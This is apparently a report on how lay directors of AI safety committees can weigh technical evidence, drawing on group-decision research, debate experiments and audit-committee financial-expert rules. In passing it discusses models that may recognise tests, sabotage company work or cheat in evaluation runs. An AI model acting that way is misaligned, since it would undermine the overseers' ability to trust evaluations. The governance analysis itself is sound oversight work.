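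This could be a mistake. Suppose a risk report gives two reasons why a model is unlikely to sabotage the company's work: it behaved well in tests, and it isn't capable enough to do much damage unnoticed. The reviewer thinks the tests were weak, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested, but agrees that it isn't very capable. The company and the reviewer both conclude that the risk is low. But that conclusion now rests entirely on the model's limited ability, and the company is about to train a more capable model.

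A lay director could act on such a review without settling the technical argument. They could ask the reviewer whether the conclusion would still hold if the disputed part of the report were wrong, and what change in the next model would alter the conclusion. They could then make management fix the weak tests before the next release. But the director couldn't judge whether the reviewer was right about the tests, and would need someone else to do so if management insisted that the tests were fine.

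### Audits required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic both invited their assessors and can presumably stop inviting them. State law will make some outside checks harder to avoid. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California is due to have a register of AI auditors.

A legal duty to hold an audit helps the committee, because management can no longer argue that a check is unnecessary or badly timed. But an annual audit may come too late. About two months passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor who came once a year could have found out only after the episode was over. A register of auditors would help lay members avoid unqualified ones if the state sets serious conditions for joining. It wouldn't help them work out which qualified auditor understands a particular kind of test, and an auditor who meets every formal condition can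 still depend on a developer for most of its income.

### Choosing an adviser

The obvious objection to all these remedies is that members who can't assess the evidence may not be able to assess an adviser either. If two advisers disagree, the members again have to judge evidence they can't evaluate.

The objection is partly right. An outside assessor produces more technical evidence, so a committee that receives Transluce's full findings still needs a technical adviser who can explain them and has no stake in defending them. Lay members also have few assessors to choose from. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo did joint research with OpenAI before it began assessing the company. If METR overlooks a kind of risk, two of the most important safety committees may overlook it too. Assessors also need the developer's goodwill to keep their access, so those who complain least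 may be the most likely to keep it.

But choosing an adviser is easier than assessing a model. Members can find out who pays an adviser, whether the adviser hopes for a job at the company and whether their past warnings turned out to be right. Transluce, for example, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Laypeople are far from perfect at choosing between experts, but the committee can make this choice months before a release, without time pressure.

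When two advisers disagree, a committee can hold the release until a further test resolves the matter, just as it could if two expert members disagreed. It doesn't have to decide which adviser is right. This doesn't work when the advisers disagree about whether any test would be convincing, which is quite possible with a model that can recognise tests. The members then have to decide how much risk to accept while the experts remain divided, and they can't delegate that decision to an adviser.

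## How groups use the few members who understand the evidence

An expert member's knowledge helps a safety committee only if it comes up in discussion and the other members give it the right weight. Psychologists have studied both conditions for decades, mostly by putting students in small groups and controlling what each student knows. Groups that simply talk things over do badly in these experiments, though some easy changes to the discussion seem to help.

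### A fact that only one member knows

A hypothetical committee of five is discussing whether to release a model. All five have read in management's briefing that the model failed 300 attempts at a break-in exercise, that its safeguards blocked almost every harmful request, and that a competitor has already released something similar. Only the expert member knows, from talking to a tester, that the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes. A real break-in would take hours, so the 300 failures are weak evidence and the committee should ask for a longer test.

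The time limit may never come up. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know has a 92% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6^5), while the time limit, which only one member knows about, has a 40% chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and four of the five arrived in favour of release.

Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know separately. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), 228 psychology students met in groups of four to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight merits to the others' four each, and all three had the same number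 of faults.

In 18 groups every student read everything about the candidates, and 15 of the groups (83%) chose A. In another 38 groups each student read about all of A's faults but only two of A's eight merits, though the four students together had all eight. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, even though the experimenters had warned the students that others might have different information.

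Discussion made the students' choices slightly worse. In the groups where the information favoured candidate B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. They also remembered more of the winner's merits afterwards, but most of them had read about those merits at the start, so the discussion mainly reminded them of reasons for their original preference.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of that time on what everyone already knew, so adding members to a committee is unlikely to solve the problem.

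The 2012 analysis also compared two ways a group can use facts that only some members know. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of these facts mentioned at all had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of the decision, while the share of the discussion spent on them had a correlation of only 0.25. Squared, these correlations account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. So mentioning every such fact seems to matter more than discussing them at length. These are correlations, and groups that share more may also be better in other ways. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found much the same in three-person groups choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information a group discussed affected the quality of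 its decision.

Mentioning a relevant fact to the group isn't always enough, because people judge new information by whether it fits what they already think. *Beyond group level* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members exchanged every relevant fact.

These experiments used facts that any student could understand, such as a candidate's popular view on dormitory visiting hours. A director who hears about the ten-minute limit will probably understand it too, but many flaws in an evaluation are harder to explain. A lay member may hear the decisive fact without realising it is decisive, and then has to decide how much to trust the person who says it is.

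### Too little deference and too much

Pairs and groups do best when they weight each opinion by how reliable its owner has been, but people are not very good at this. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, had pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China make visual judgements together, and measured how much weight each person gave to the other's opinion. People gave the two opinions nearly equal weight whatever the difference in ability, even when the experimenters told them who was better or paid them for the pair's accuracy.

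*Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* explains that in this kind of experiment, the better judge listens too much to the worse one, who listens too little in return. Working together improved partners' results when they had similar ability. When their abilities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone, according to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*.

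Committee rules weight members equally by giving each one vote. Suppose an expert member is right about a technical question 90% of the time and each of four lay members is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote would be right about 79% of the time, so the committee would be right 11 percentage points less often by voting than by following the expert.

But suppose the question is about biology and the expert is a computer scientist who, like everyone else, is right only 60% of the time. Following the expert would give the right answer 60% of the time, while a vote would give it 68% of the time, so deferring would be a mistake. The members can't tell which case they are in from the expert's general reputation for brilliance. They need to know how reliable the expert is on that particular question.

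The reason people weight opinions so equally is unclear. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that they may want to avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision. Both motives seem at least as strong on a committee that might be blamed for a catastrophe. Members of small groups also tend to match one another's confidence, which further hides differences in ability.

These experiments are weak evidence that lay directors usually give experts too little weight. The pairs were judging images, a task for which nobody had formal credentials. A professor of machine learning has a title and publications, and uses terms the other members don't understand, so a lay member may well defer too much. People in the experiments could also learn quickly who was right, whereas a safety committee that approves a release may never find out whether it made the right decision or was lucky.

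### From student groups to boards

Stasser and Titus collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so their students had to argue from memory. Board directors have their papers in front of them, and can adjourn, send for a member of staff or ask for another test. They also have legal duties and far more at stake than course credit. Higher stakes may not help much, though, since *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which groups had a common goal and money depending on the result, and still chose the inferior option most of the time.

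A board's task is harder in other respects. The students collectively held all the information they needed, whereas management still holds much of what a safety committee needs when its meeting starts. The students were also equals with no obligations to one another, but directors may hope for another term, depend on the chair's goodwill or have known the chief executive for years. The experimenters had defined a best candidate, while a committee may have to choose between options whose merits nobody has measured.

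The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that a committee will overlook what its expert knows. They don't show how often this will happen, because they measured the effect among students and its size may differ on boards.

Daniel Forbes and Frances Milliken tried to apply research on groups to boards in *Cognition and Corporate Governance* (1999). They pointed out that a board produces almost nothing except judgements, and that its members meet only occasionally and briefly. They also distinguished between the knowledge directors have and the knowledge the board uses. OpenAI's directors had plenty of knowledge in 2023, but one of them, the company's chief scientist, kept his doubts about the chief executive from the independent directors for months.

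Cohesion, meaning how closely members are bound to one another and how much they want to stay in agreement, affects how much of that knowledge the group uses. Forbes and Milliken argued that a board needs some cohesion. Directors who hardly know or trust one another won't share half-formed worries, and may not know whom to ask about what. With more cohesion, they speak more freely and disagreement feels less like an attack. Past some point, however, they start to value getting along more than getting the right answer, and keep awkward questions to themselves. The board's performance should therefore rise with cohesion at first and then fall.

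An experiment by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, supports the first half of this account. Three-person groups tried to identify the culprit in a fictional crime. When all members had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had some unique clues, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better because they pooled their clues, while strangers only added up their opinions. A safety committee with one or two experts is much more like the second case, so its members would benefit from spending time together before their first difficult release.

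The second half of the account, that a group can be too cohesive, has less evidence behind it here. Forbes and Milliken offered a theory with no data of their own, and they gave no figure for how much cohesion is too much. Committee members can still watch for signs of it, such as two years without a split vote or a request that annoyed management. In that case, the members may be agreeing because the company is doing everything right, or because they have stopped checking.

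### When most directors are experts

A board with one expert is likely to waste what that person knows, but appointing only experts may also be risky. In *When Experts Become Liabilities* (2016), John Almandoz and András Tilcsik followed local banks in the United States and found that, among those facing a lot of uncertainty, banks with a larger share of career bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

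Almandoz and Tilcsik proposed three reasons for this. Bankers may rely on habits that worked in ordinary conditions and notice too late that conditions have changed. They may also be overconfident. And a board with many bankers may argue less, because its members share assumptions and respect one another's expertise, so nobody asks the naive questions a dentist or shopkeeper might.

All three could easily apply to AI. An expert who has watched models fail a certain exercise for years may be slow to accept that a new one can do it. But the study is weak evidence that expertise itself caused the failures, because banks did not choose their directors at random. A bank that planned to grow aggressively may have recruited bankers for that purpose, and would have been more likely to fail whoever sat on its board. Almandoz and Tilcsik could adjust for differences they could measure, but not for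 all of the founders' plans.

The finding also comes from boards with a high share of experts, so it is little guide to what happens when a board with no experts adds one or two. The nearest equivalent of a bank board full of bankers would be a safety committee full of people who had spent their careers at AI developers. An expert who had spent a career finding faults in other people's models might have quite different habits.

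*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AI that matches people at every mental task. It proposes a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of larger models. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board at each stage, and could go on to the next only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

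Hastings-Woodhouse draws on the Manhattan Project to argue that experts should have votes. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice. She fears that experts in such a role are there for show. She prefers the example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety, though that board can only make recommendations.

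She also warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification for judging catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety concepts. A company could appoint a celebrated researcher to its safety committee and still have no member who had thought much about how a model might deceive its testers.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss bodies that promote ethical behaviour at AI companies, which may sit inside or outside the company and are usually separate from its board of directors. They expect most such bodies to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, and argue that people from different backgrounds are more likely to spot new risks. Members who can't interpret an outside audit could invite someone from the company's technical safety team to help.

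A safety committee would need to apply that last suggestion carefully. The safety team knows the models well, but it is part of management, and the audit may cover its own work. A technical adviser paid by the committee would be a better guide, and the safety team could be there to answer questions.

The two proposals give their boards different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board to judge technical safety and, as far as possible, leave strategy to others. Schuett and colleagues envision boards that might also interpret a company's principles or protect whistleblowers. A safety committee has to both judge the evidence and decide how much risk to accept, so it needs more than technical skill.

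On the evidence so far, a mixed committee looks better than an all-expert one, provided it has at least two experts. In 25 groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment, three members agreed at the outset and the fourth preferred another candidate, who never won. All seven groups that found the best candidate when information was split among members had started with at least two supporters of that candidate. Seven groups of students are weak evidence, and the researchers didn't set out to test this, but a lone expert who disagrees with everyone else is in the same position as the fourth member in those 25 groups. OpenAI's committee relied on a single expert until September 2026.

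### Changing how the group talks

Researchers have tested many ways of helping groups to use what their members know. Nicholson and colleagues sort the earlier experiments by whether they brought out more information and whether the decisions got better:

| What the researchers changed | More information came out | Decisions improved |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the group | No | No |
| Made the group accountable to an outside audience | No | No |
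| Trained members to watch for missing information | Yes | No |
| Made each member argue for one option | Yes | No |
| Made it clear which members knew what | Yes | Yes |
| Included a member who disagreed | Yes | Yes |
| Made the group rank all the options | Yes | Yes |

The failure of accountability suggests that publicity alone won't make safety committees careful. Members who know that others will judge them may try harder, but trying harder in an ordinary discussion doesn't bring out what only one member knows.

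Making it clear who knows what is probably the easiest remedy to adopt. At the start of each review, the chair could go through the main questions and name the member best able to answer each one. That might be a machine learning researcher for a question about attacks on safeguards, and a doctor for one about laboratory work. For some questions no member would be qualified, and the committee would then know to find an adviser. American companies already do a crude version of this when they disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert. But labelling someone an expert on everything technical would be worse than using no label, because other members would be more likely to defer to a computer scientist about biology.

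Having the committee rank its options is another fairly simple change. A committee voting yes or no on a release will mostly discuss the release. If it must also rank a delay, a limited release and a release with stronger safeguards, somebody has to make the case for each.

The order of discussion also matters. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) told some groups to exchange facts before anyone stated a preference, and 40% of them solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that began with their preferences. Briefings usually put management's recommendation to release on the first page, before the evidence. The committee could ask for the evidence a few days before the meeting and hear the recommendation there, which would take almost no extra work.

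Nicholson and colleagues asked groups that were choosing whom to hire to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and to explain why. The groups exchanged more information and made better decisions. Lay members can take a full part in this exercise even if they don't know how a test works. For example, they can ask what the committee would most regret not having asked if the model broke into a hospital's computers next month.

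### Real and assigned disagreement

Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make the decision harder to carry out. Based on similar experiments, the researchers suspected that the benefit would be smaller when the hidden profile was stronger, which is when a committee would need it most.

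A member who really disagrees seems to be more useful than one assigned to play devil's advocate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did. This may be because people can dismiss an assigned argument as a performance. The group may also feel that it has considered the other side when it has only heard it presented.

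Disagreement does not guarantee that a group will share the information it needs. Stasser and Titus set up some groups so that members were split between the two weaker candidates, expecting the argument to bring out A's merits. Only two of these 17 groups chose A, compared with five of the 21 groups in which most information favoured B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The members were arguing over the wrong candidates. Similarly, two directors can argue about whether to release a model in March or April without discovering that the break-in test was worthless.

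A committee should look for people who already doubt the conclusion, instead of asking a loyal member to play devil's advocate. Some of these people will work for the company. The chair could ask management which employee was least comfortable with the release and hear from that person directly, with an assurance that they would not be punished for speaking. If management says everyone was comfortable, the chair may want to ask someone outside management.

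### Briefings by two opponents

A committee could go further and hear two experts argue against each other. Researchers have tested this method, usually called debate, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. The judge in these experiments is in much the same position as a lay committee member.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges answered questions about a long story that only the debaters could read, and the debaters could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time when two debaters argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues then used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*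 (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help.

The models behind these results are now outdated, but the main weakness was the choice of task, because the answer was in the story and a debater could quote the passage that settled it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with AI models as the judges. Debate still did better than a single adviser, but it reliably beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers on opposite sides than after hearing one.

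The comparison with a single adviser matters most to a safety committee, because management acts as one when it briefs the committee in favor of release. Management is presumably wrong less than half the time, so adding an opponent may help less than it did in the experiments. Disputes about models are also harder to settle by quoting a source. Both sides in an argument about a time horizon could cite real figures, though a lay member would at least learn that the runs in which the model cheated can be counted in more than one way.

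Who does the arguing also seems to matter. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues made each member of a three-person group the advocate for one candidate. The groups discussed more information but did not make better choices. Their members had to argue a side before deciding, whereas the judges in the debate experiments only listened. Committee members should probably leave the advocacy to management and an outside assessor, and give each side the other's written case in time to reply to it.

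### How a layperson can choose between experts

After such a debate the lay members must still decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how anyone could do this rationally in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He identified five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments that the experts make, and how well each answers the other's;
- how many other experts agree with each side;
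- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including their credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman saw problems with most of these. A layperson can't check the technical premises of an argument, so they have to judge from how the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence in favour of the first, but the first may only be better at debating. A committee can reduce this problem by having the experts argue in writing, where thinking quickly is less of an advantage.

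The number of experts who hold a view is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman argued that if twenty researchers hold a view because they all trust the same teacher, the nineteenth and twentieth add nothing to what the teacher has already said. The same applies when three teams at a company endorse a safety case after reading the same test report. People find it hard to allow for such repetition, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes some group failures to that difficulty, because repetition alone gives an argument more weight. A lay member can ask each team whether it examined the test transcripts or only the summary.

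A committee can find out what an adviser's interests are more easily than it can decide how much weight to give them. An employee with shares in the developer has a reason to favour a release, and a critic who has built a career on warnings has a reason to report new dangers. Goldman's test works best when only one side has an obvious bias, which will be rare among people who know enough to advise a safety committee.

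He had most hope for track records, which a layperson can check even in a field they don't understand. He explained that a claim only experts can assess at first may later become one that anyone can check. For example, people without training can't tell whether an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse is correct, but on the predicted day they can look up and see whether it happens.

Many claims about AI models can be tested against later events, as eclipse predictions can. Before a release, the committee could ask management and its own adviser to write down the probability that outsiders will get past the safeguards within 30 days, or that the company will have to withdraw a feature. After a few releases, the lay members could compare the forecasts with what happened and get some idea of whom to trust about the next one. The method works for failures that are fairly common and not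 too harmful. It can't show who is right about a catastrophe that has never happened, and someone who forecasts small failures well may still be wrong about a large one.

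## Corporate audit committees and the financial expert rule

An audit committee oversees a company's accounts and the outside accountants who check them. For more than twenty years, American companies have put a designated financial expert on this committee, most of whose members are lay people. The members face much the same problem as those of an AI safety committee, because management prepares the figures and many directors could not find a mistake in them without help. Researchers have studied audit committees more than any other attempt to mix experts and lay members on a board, though mostly from the outside because the meetings are private.

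### The arrangement since 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act and the stock exchanges' rules give the audit committee of a listed American company most of what a lay committee could ask for:

- Every member must be independent and financially literate. For Nasdaq, literacy means being able to read and understand basic financial statements, such as a balance sheet.
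- The company must disclose whether at least one member is a financial expert, and explain why if none is.
- The company must pay for any advisers the committee thinks it needs.
- The outside auditor answers to the committee, which chooses the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work.

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives often chose the auditor in practice, so an auditor who questioned the figures risked losing a client. Now a lay committee member who can't tell whether an estimate is too optimistic can ask an auditor whom management cannot dismiss.

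According to Deloitte's *Audit committee requirements*, an audit committee needs at least three independent members, but none of them has to be a financial expert as defined by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A company without such an expert only has to disclose this in its annual report, but few large companies were willing to do so. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports that the share of S&P 500 boards that named at least one expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004, and the number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Some of the increase came from giving the title to existing committee members, which companies previously had little reason to do. But nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees that year were also new to the board, so companies were also recruiting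 new directors.

### How the definition of an expert grew

The Act (now under *Disclosure of audit committee financial expert* in the U.S. Code) told the SEC to consider whether a person had education and experience as, for example, a public accountant, auditor or chief financial officer. The SEC's proposal (2002) stayed close to that list. Its definition of an expert drew more comments than any other part of the proposal, and most of those commenters thought it too strict. Small companies feared they would find nobody who qualified. Some commenters argued that directors who oversee the accounts don't need to know how to produce them, and a few thought an expert member unnecessary because the committee could hire an expert.

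The SEC's final rule (2003) was looser in several respects:

| | Proposed in 2002 | Adopted in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates and reserves | Experience applying accounting principles to comparable ones | Ability to assess how the principles apply to them in general |
| Financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing them | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating them, or actively supervising people who do |
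| Internal controls | Experience | Understanding |
| What the company discloses | The number and names of its experts | Whether it has at least one, and that person's name |

Both versions also required an understanding of accounting principles and of what an audit committee does.

The change to supervision mattered most. The SEC tried to keep it narrow by requiring supervisors to take part in resolving accounting questions and to have expertise at least comparable to that of the people they supervise, and it said companies should not presume that a chief executive qualifies. But a company's own board decides who meets the test, and the final rule also accepts "other relevant experience".

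An investor may see the title "financial expert" in an annual report for either a former auditor or a former chief executive who oversaw a finance department. The auditor could work through a doubtful estimate alone, while the chief executive might need the finance staff to explain it, as the other members do. Those members may also stop seeking outside help because they believe they have an expert. Under the 2002 proposal, a company whose best candidate was such a former chief executive would probably have had to disclose that it had no expert.

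Boards may have used the wider definition with some restraint. In the survey reported in *Characteristics of audit committee financial experts*, boards were more likely to choose directors with accounting certification as their financial experts, and less likely to choose directors who had been chief executives.

The SEC refused to let a committee claim a "collective" expert by spreading the five required attributes among its members. Congress had written "at least 1 member", so one person must have all five. Splitting the attributes could also let errors through. If one member understands estimates and another understands internal controls, each may assume that the other has checked a figure that depends on both.

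Commenters worried that courts would hold the named expert to a higher standard than the rest of the committee. The SEC therefore wrote into the rule that being named the expert does not increase that member's duties or liability, or reduce those of the other members. So a lay member can't use the expert's presence as an excuse for not paying attention.

### What experts notice

*Evaluating financial reporting quality* (McDaniel, Martin and Maines, 2002) compared how financial experts and people who were merely financially literate evaluated the quality of financial reporting. The literate readers were more likely to raise concerns about items that were prominent in the business press or happened only once, while the experts were more likely to question less prominent items that recurred from year to year. Each group also gave comparatively harsher ratings to the kind of item it tended to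 notice.

Suppose a company closes a factory and also slightly lowers its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. A financially literate director will ask about the closure because it is in the newspapers. A financial expert is more likely than that director to ask about the change to the estimate, which is duller but could raise reported profits every year.

Experts' overall judgements were also more closely tied than the literate readers' to their assessments of qualities that the accounting standards name, such as relevance. This suggests that experts had a more consistent method for reaching a conclusion from the details.

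The results support a mixed committee, because each group tended to notice things the other was less likely to raise. McDaniel and colleagues expected that adding experts would change what audit committees discuss. However, they studied people's evaluations rather than board decisions, so their results can't show whether the rest of a committee would act on an expert's concern about a routine item.

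A lay member of an AI safety committee could easily have the same blind spot. They will ask whether a model could help make a biological weapon, because they have read about that danger. They are less likely to ask why the testers have allowed a little less time per attempt in each of the last four evaluations.

### What investors thought the experts were worth

Share prices offer some evidence on whether the SEC was right to widen the definition. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, Defond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 outside directors whom companies appointed to audit committees before the Act's rules took effect. They measured the three-day abnormal return around each announcement, which is the change in share price beyond what the market's movement would explain. Prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise, but did not react when the member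 had another kind of financial expertise. CFO magazine put the average effect at 1.3%.

The rise occurred mostly at companies that were already well governed. DeFond and colleagues suggest that strong governance helps a company use an expert's skill. An accountant who joins a board that never challenges the chief executive may achieve little.

Other studies found that investors liked experts, but they are less informative about the definition. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* covers 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001, most of them by small Nasdaq companies, and reports that share prices rose when the new member had financial expertise. Companies did not have to announce these appointments, so they may have publicised the ones they expected investors to welcome. CFO also describes a study by Douglas Coates, M. Laurentius Marais and a colleague.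 It found that companies that added accounting experts between 2000 and 2004 had share prices averaging 4.6% higher than companies that did not, but that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups.

The comparison by Defond and colleagues is more convincing because all of their directors were joining audit committees and only the kind of expertise differed. It still measures what investors expected, and investors could be wrong about how much an accountant would help. But if they were right, the SEC gave the title of financial expert to a group of people whose presence made no visible difference.

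### Whether the other members listen

Committees rarely let researchers watch them, so the evidence on deference is indirect. *Effects of individual task-specific experience in audit committee oversight* studies decisions about goodwill, which is roughly what a company paid for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. If the business turns out to be worth less, the company must write off some of the goodwill, which executives may resist because it amounts to admitting they overpaid.

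Members' experience with the task was associated with write-off decisions. This association did not change when the experienced member also held an appointed position or had other marks of high status. The author interprets this to mean that relevant experience itself gives a member more influence in the group. That would be good news, because colleagues would be deferring to knowledge of the question rather than to status. But the study infers what happened in the meeting from company records, and an experienced member might instead have persuaded management beforehand, without influencing the other directors.

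By contrast, the American Accounting Association's *The Accounting Financial Expertise of the Audit Committee Chair and Oversight Effectiveness* summarises research in which accounting expertise among ordinary members did not significantly improve oversight unless the chair had it too. Companies whose committees had an expert chair did less earnings management, which is the use of accounting choices to make profits look better, and had a lower risk of misstated accounts. They were also more likely to report weak controls and write-downs of goodwill. This suggests that the expert's position on the committee matters, perhaps because the chair decides what the committee discusses and whether it accepts an answer.

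Audit committee members also do much of their work before the meeting. In Tapestry Networks' *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020), one member described calls with managers beforehand as "dry runs" that did "the heavy lifting of committee work". If a manager needed half an hour to explain something, the member took it as a sign of a problem. A lay member could also use this useful test. But the rest of the committee may hear only the polished explanation, after one director has already accepted it. Another member addressed this by meeting the executives and then emailing colleagues to ask what they wanted to discuss. It would be better still to tell colleagues which explanations had been hard to follow.

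An expert may also improve oversight by influencing the outside auditor, even without persuading anyone on the committee. Mike Wilkins, an auditing researcher, noted in KU School of Business' *Audit committees benefit from including experts with accounting experience, study finds* (2021) that the auditor knows who sits on the committee. An auditor who expects questions from an accountant may be less likely to do too little work, or too much. In some situations, his results applied more to smaller audit firms than to the four largest, which have bigger reputations to protect.

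Audit committee members with relevant expertise don't always provide closer oversight, though. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* found that committees oversaw internal controls more extensively when members had worked in internal audit, but less extensively when members were certified public accountants. Accountants may need fewer questions to reach the same conclusion, or they may be too ready to trust auditors from their own profession. The analysis was exploratory and can't distinguish between these explanations.

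### Committees for show

Beasley and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies about six areas of their work. They wanted to know whether committees monitor management or mostly perform a ceremony that makes the company look well run. Many members said they worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid joining ceremonial committees, but the researchers found signs of both monitoring and ceremony. Members had a reason to describe themselves as diligent, so their accounts probably make the committees look better than they were.

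From outside, a ceremonial audit committee can look the same as a good one, because both have a named expert, meet on schedule and receive the auditor's report. But the ceremonial committee's members might see the agenda only after management has settled it, or they might ask the auditor whether there were any problems and move on when the answer is no.

A chief executive may also prefer a committee of this kind. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees. They were even less likely to appoint experts who were experienced, high in status and socially independent of the chief executive, or to have such experts chair the committee. Without these experts, powerful chief executives tended to use accounting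 choices to meet or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts.

If weak chief executives get strong committees, some of the good results that researchers attribute to experts may come from the chief executive's weakness. The appointment process is therefore also important in its own right, as in the reported deadlock on OpenAI's old board over adding an AI safety expert.

### Enron's accounting professor

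Enron's audit committee should have been among the best in the country. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was a retired professor of accounting and former dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, the British politician John Wakeham, had trained as an accountant. The company still collapsed in December 2001, after using partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andrew Fastow, its finance chief, ran some of those partnerships while they did business with Enron.

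Outsiders could see some of the danger. CFA Institute's *Evaluating Quality of Financial Reports* notes that by November 2000, more than a year before Enron's bankruptcy, the investor James Chanos was betting that its share price would fall. He had to work from published information, while the audit committee could call in the finance chief and the auditor.

A special committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, investigated the partnerships and reported in February 2002. It found that the board had assigned the audit committee to review the partnerships' transactions with Enron, and that the audit committee had done so only cursorily. The investigators also said that the board could not be blamed when others had apparently withheld important information from it. Jaedicke's training should have helped him recognize that the reviews were too shallow, even though it could not help with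 facts he never saw.

The committee also relied on an auditor with reasons to keep management happy. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. A Senate subcommittee later found that Andersen had told the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk, and that no member had asked for a second opinion. The directors replied that they had relied on Andersen, which had approved the accounts.

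Enron shows that having an expert is not always enough. One failure does not refute studies of hundreds of companies, though, and committees with expert chairs may still do better on average. The SEC wrote in 2003 that effective members need "both the ability and the determination to ask the right questions". Jaedicke plainly had the ability. The auditor had already described the accounting as risky, so a lay member could have asked another firm for a second opinion.

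### The cybersecurity rule that the SEC dropped

In 2022, twenty years after Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC proposed a similar disclosure for cybersecurity, a technical field that changes much faster than accounting. Companies would have had to disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise. The SEC did not define expertise, but suggested that companies consider criteria such as work experience and certifications. As with financial experts, being identified as an expert would not have increased a director's liability.

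Supporters told the SEC that investors needed the information to cast informed votes on directors. Opponents argued that cybersecurity was one of many risks and that directors needed broad skills to oversee them all. They also expected the rule to push companies into recruiting scarce experts, possibly with money better spent on cyber defences. Some feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the named directors.

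The SEC dropped the proposal when it issued its final rules in 2023. It said that it is mostly managers who design and run effective cybersecurity processes, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy often oversee these processes well without specific expertise, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters" (SEC, 2023). It also doubted that the information would be material to investors in every company. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what role management plays.

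The argument that managers run the processes is weak on its own, because managers also prepare the accounts, and Congress still wanted an expert on the committee that checks those accounts. The SEC's explanation of its decision cites no study to support the claim that generalists often do well. The shortage of experts is a better reason, at least for a rule that would have applied to thousands of companies. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so it should be possible to find two or three experts for each of their committees.

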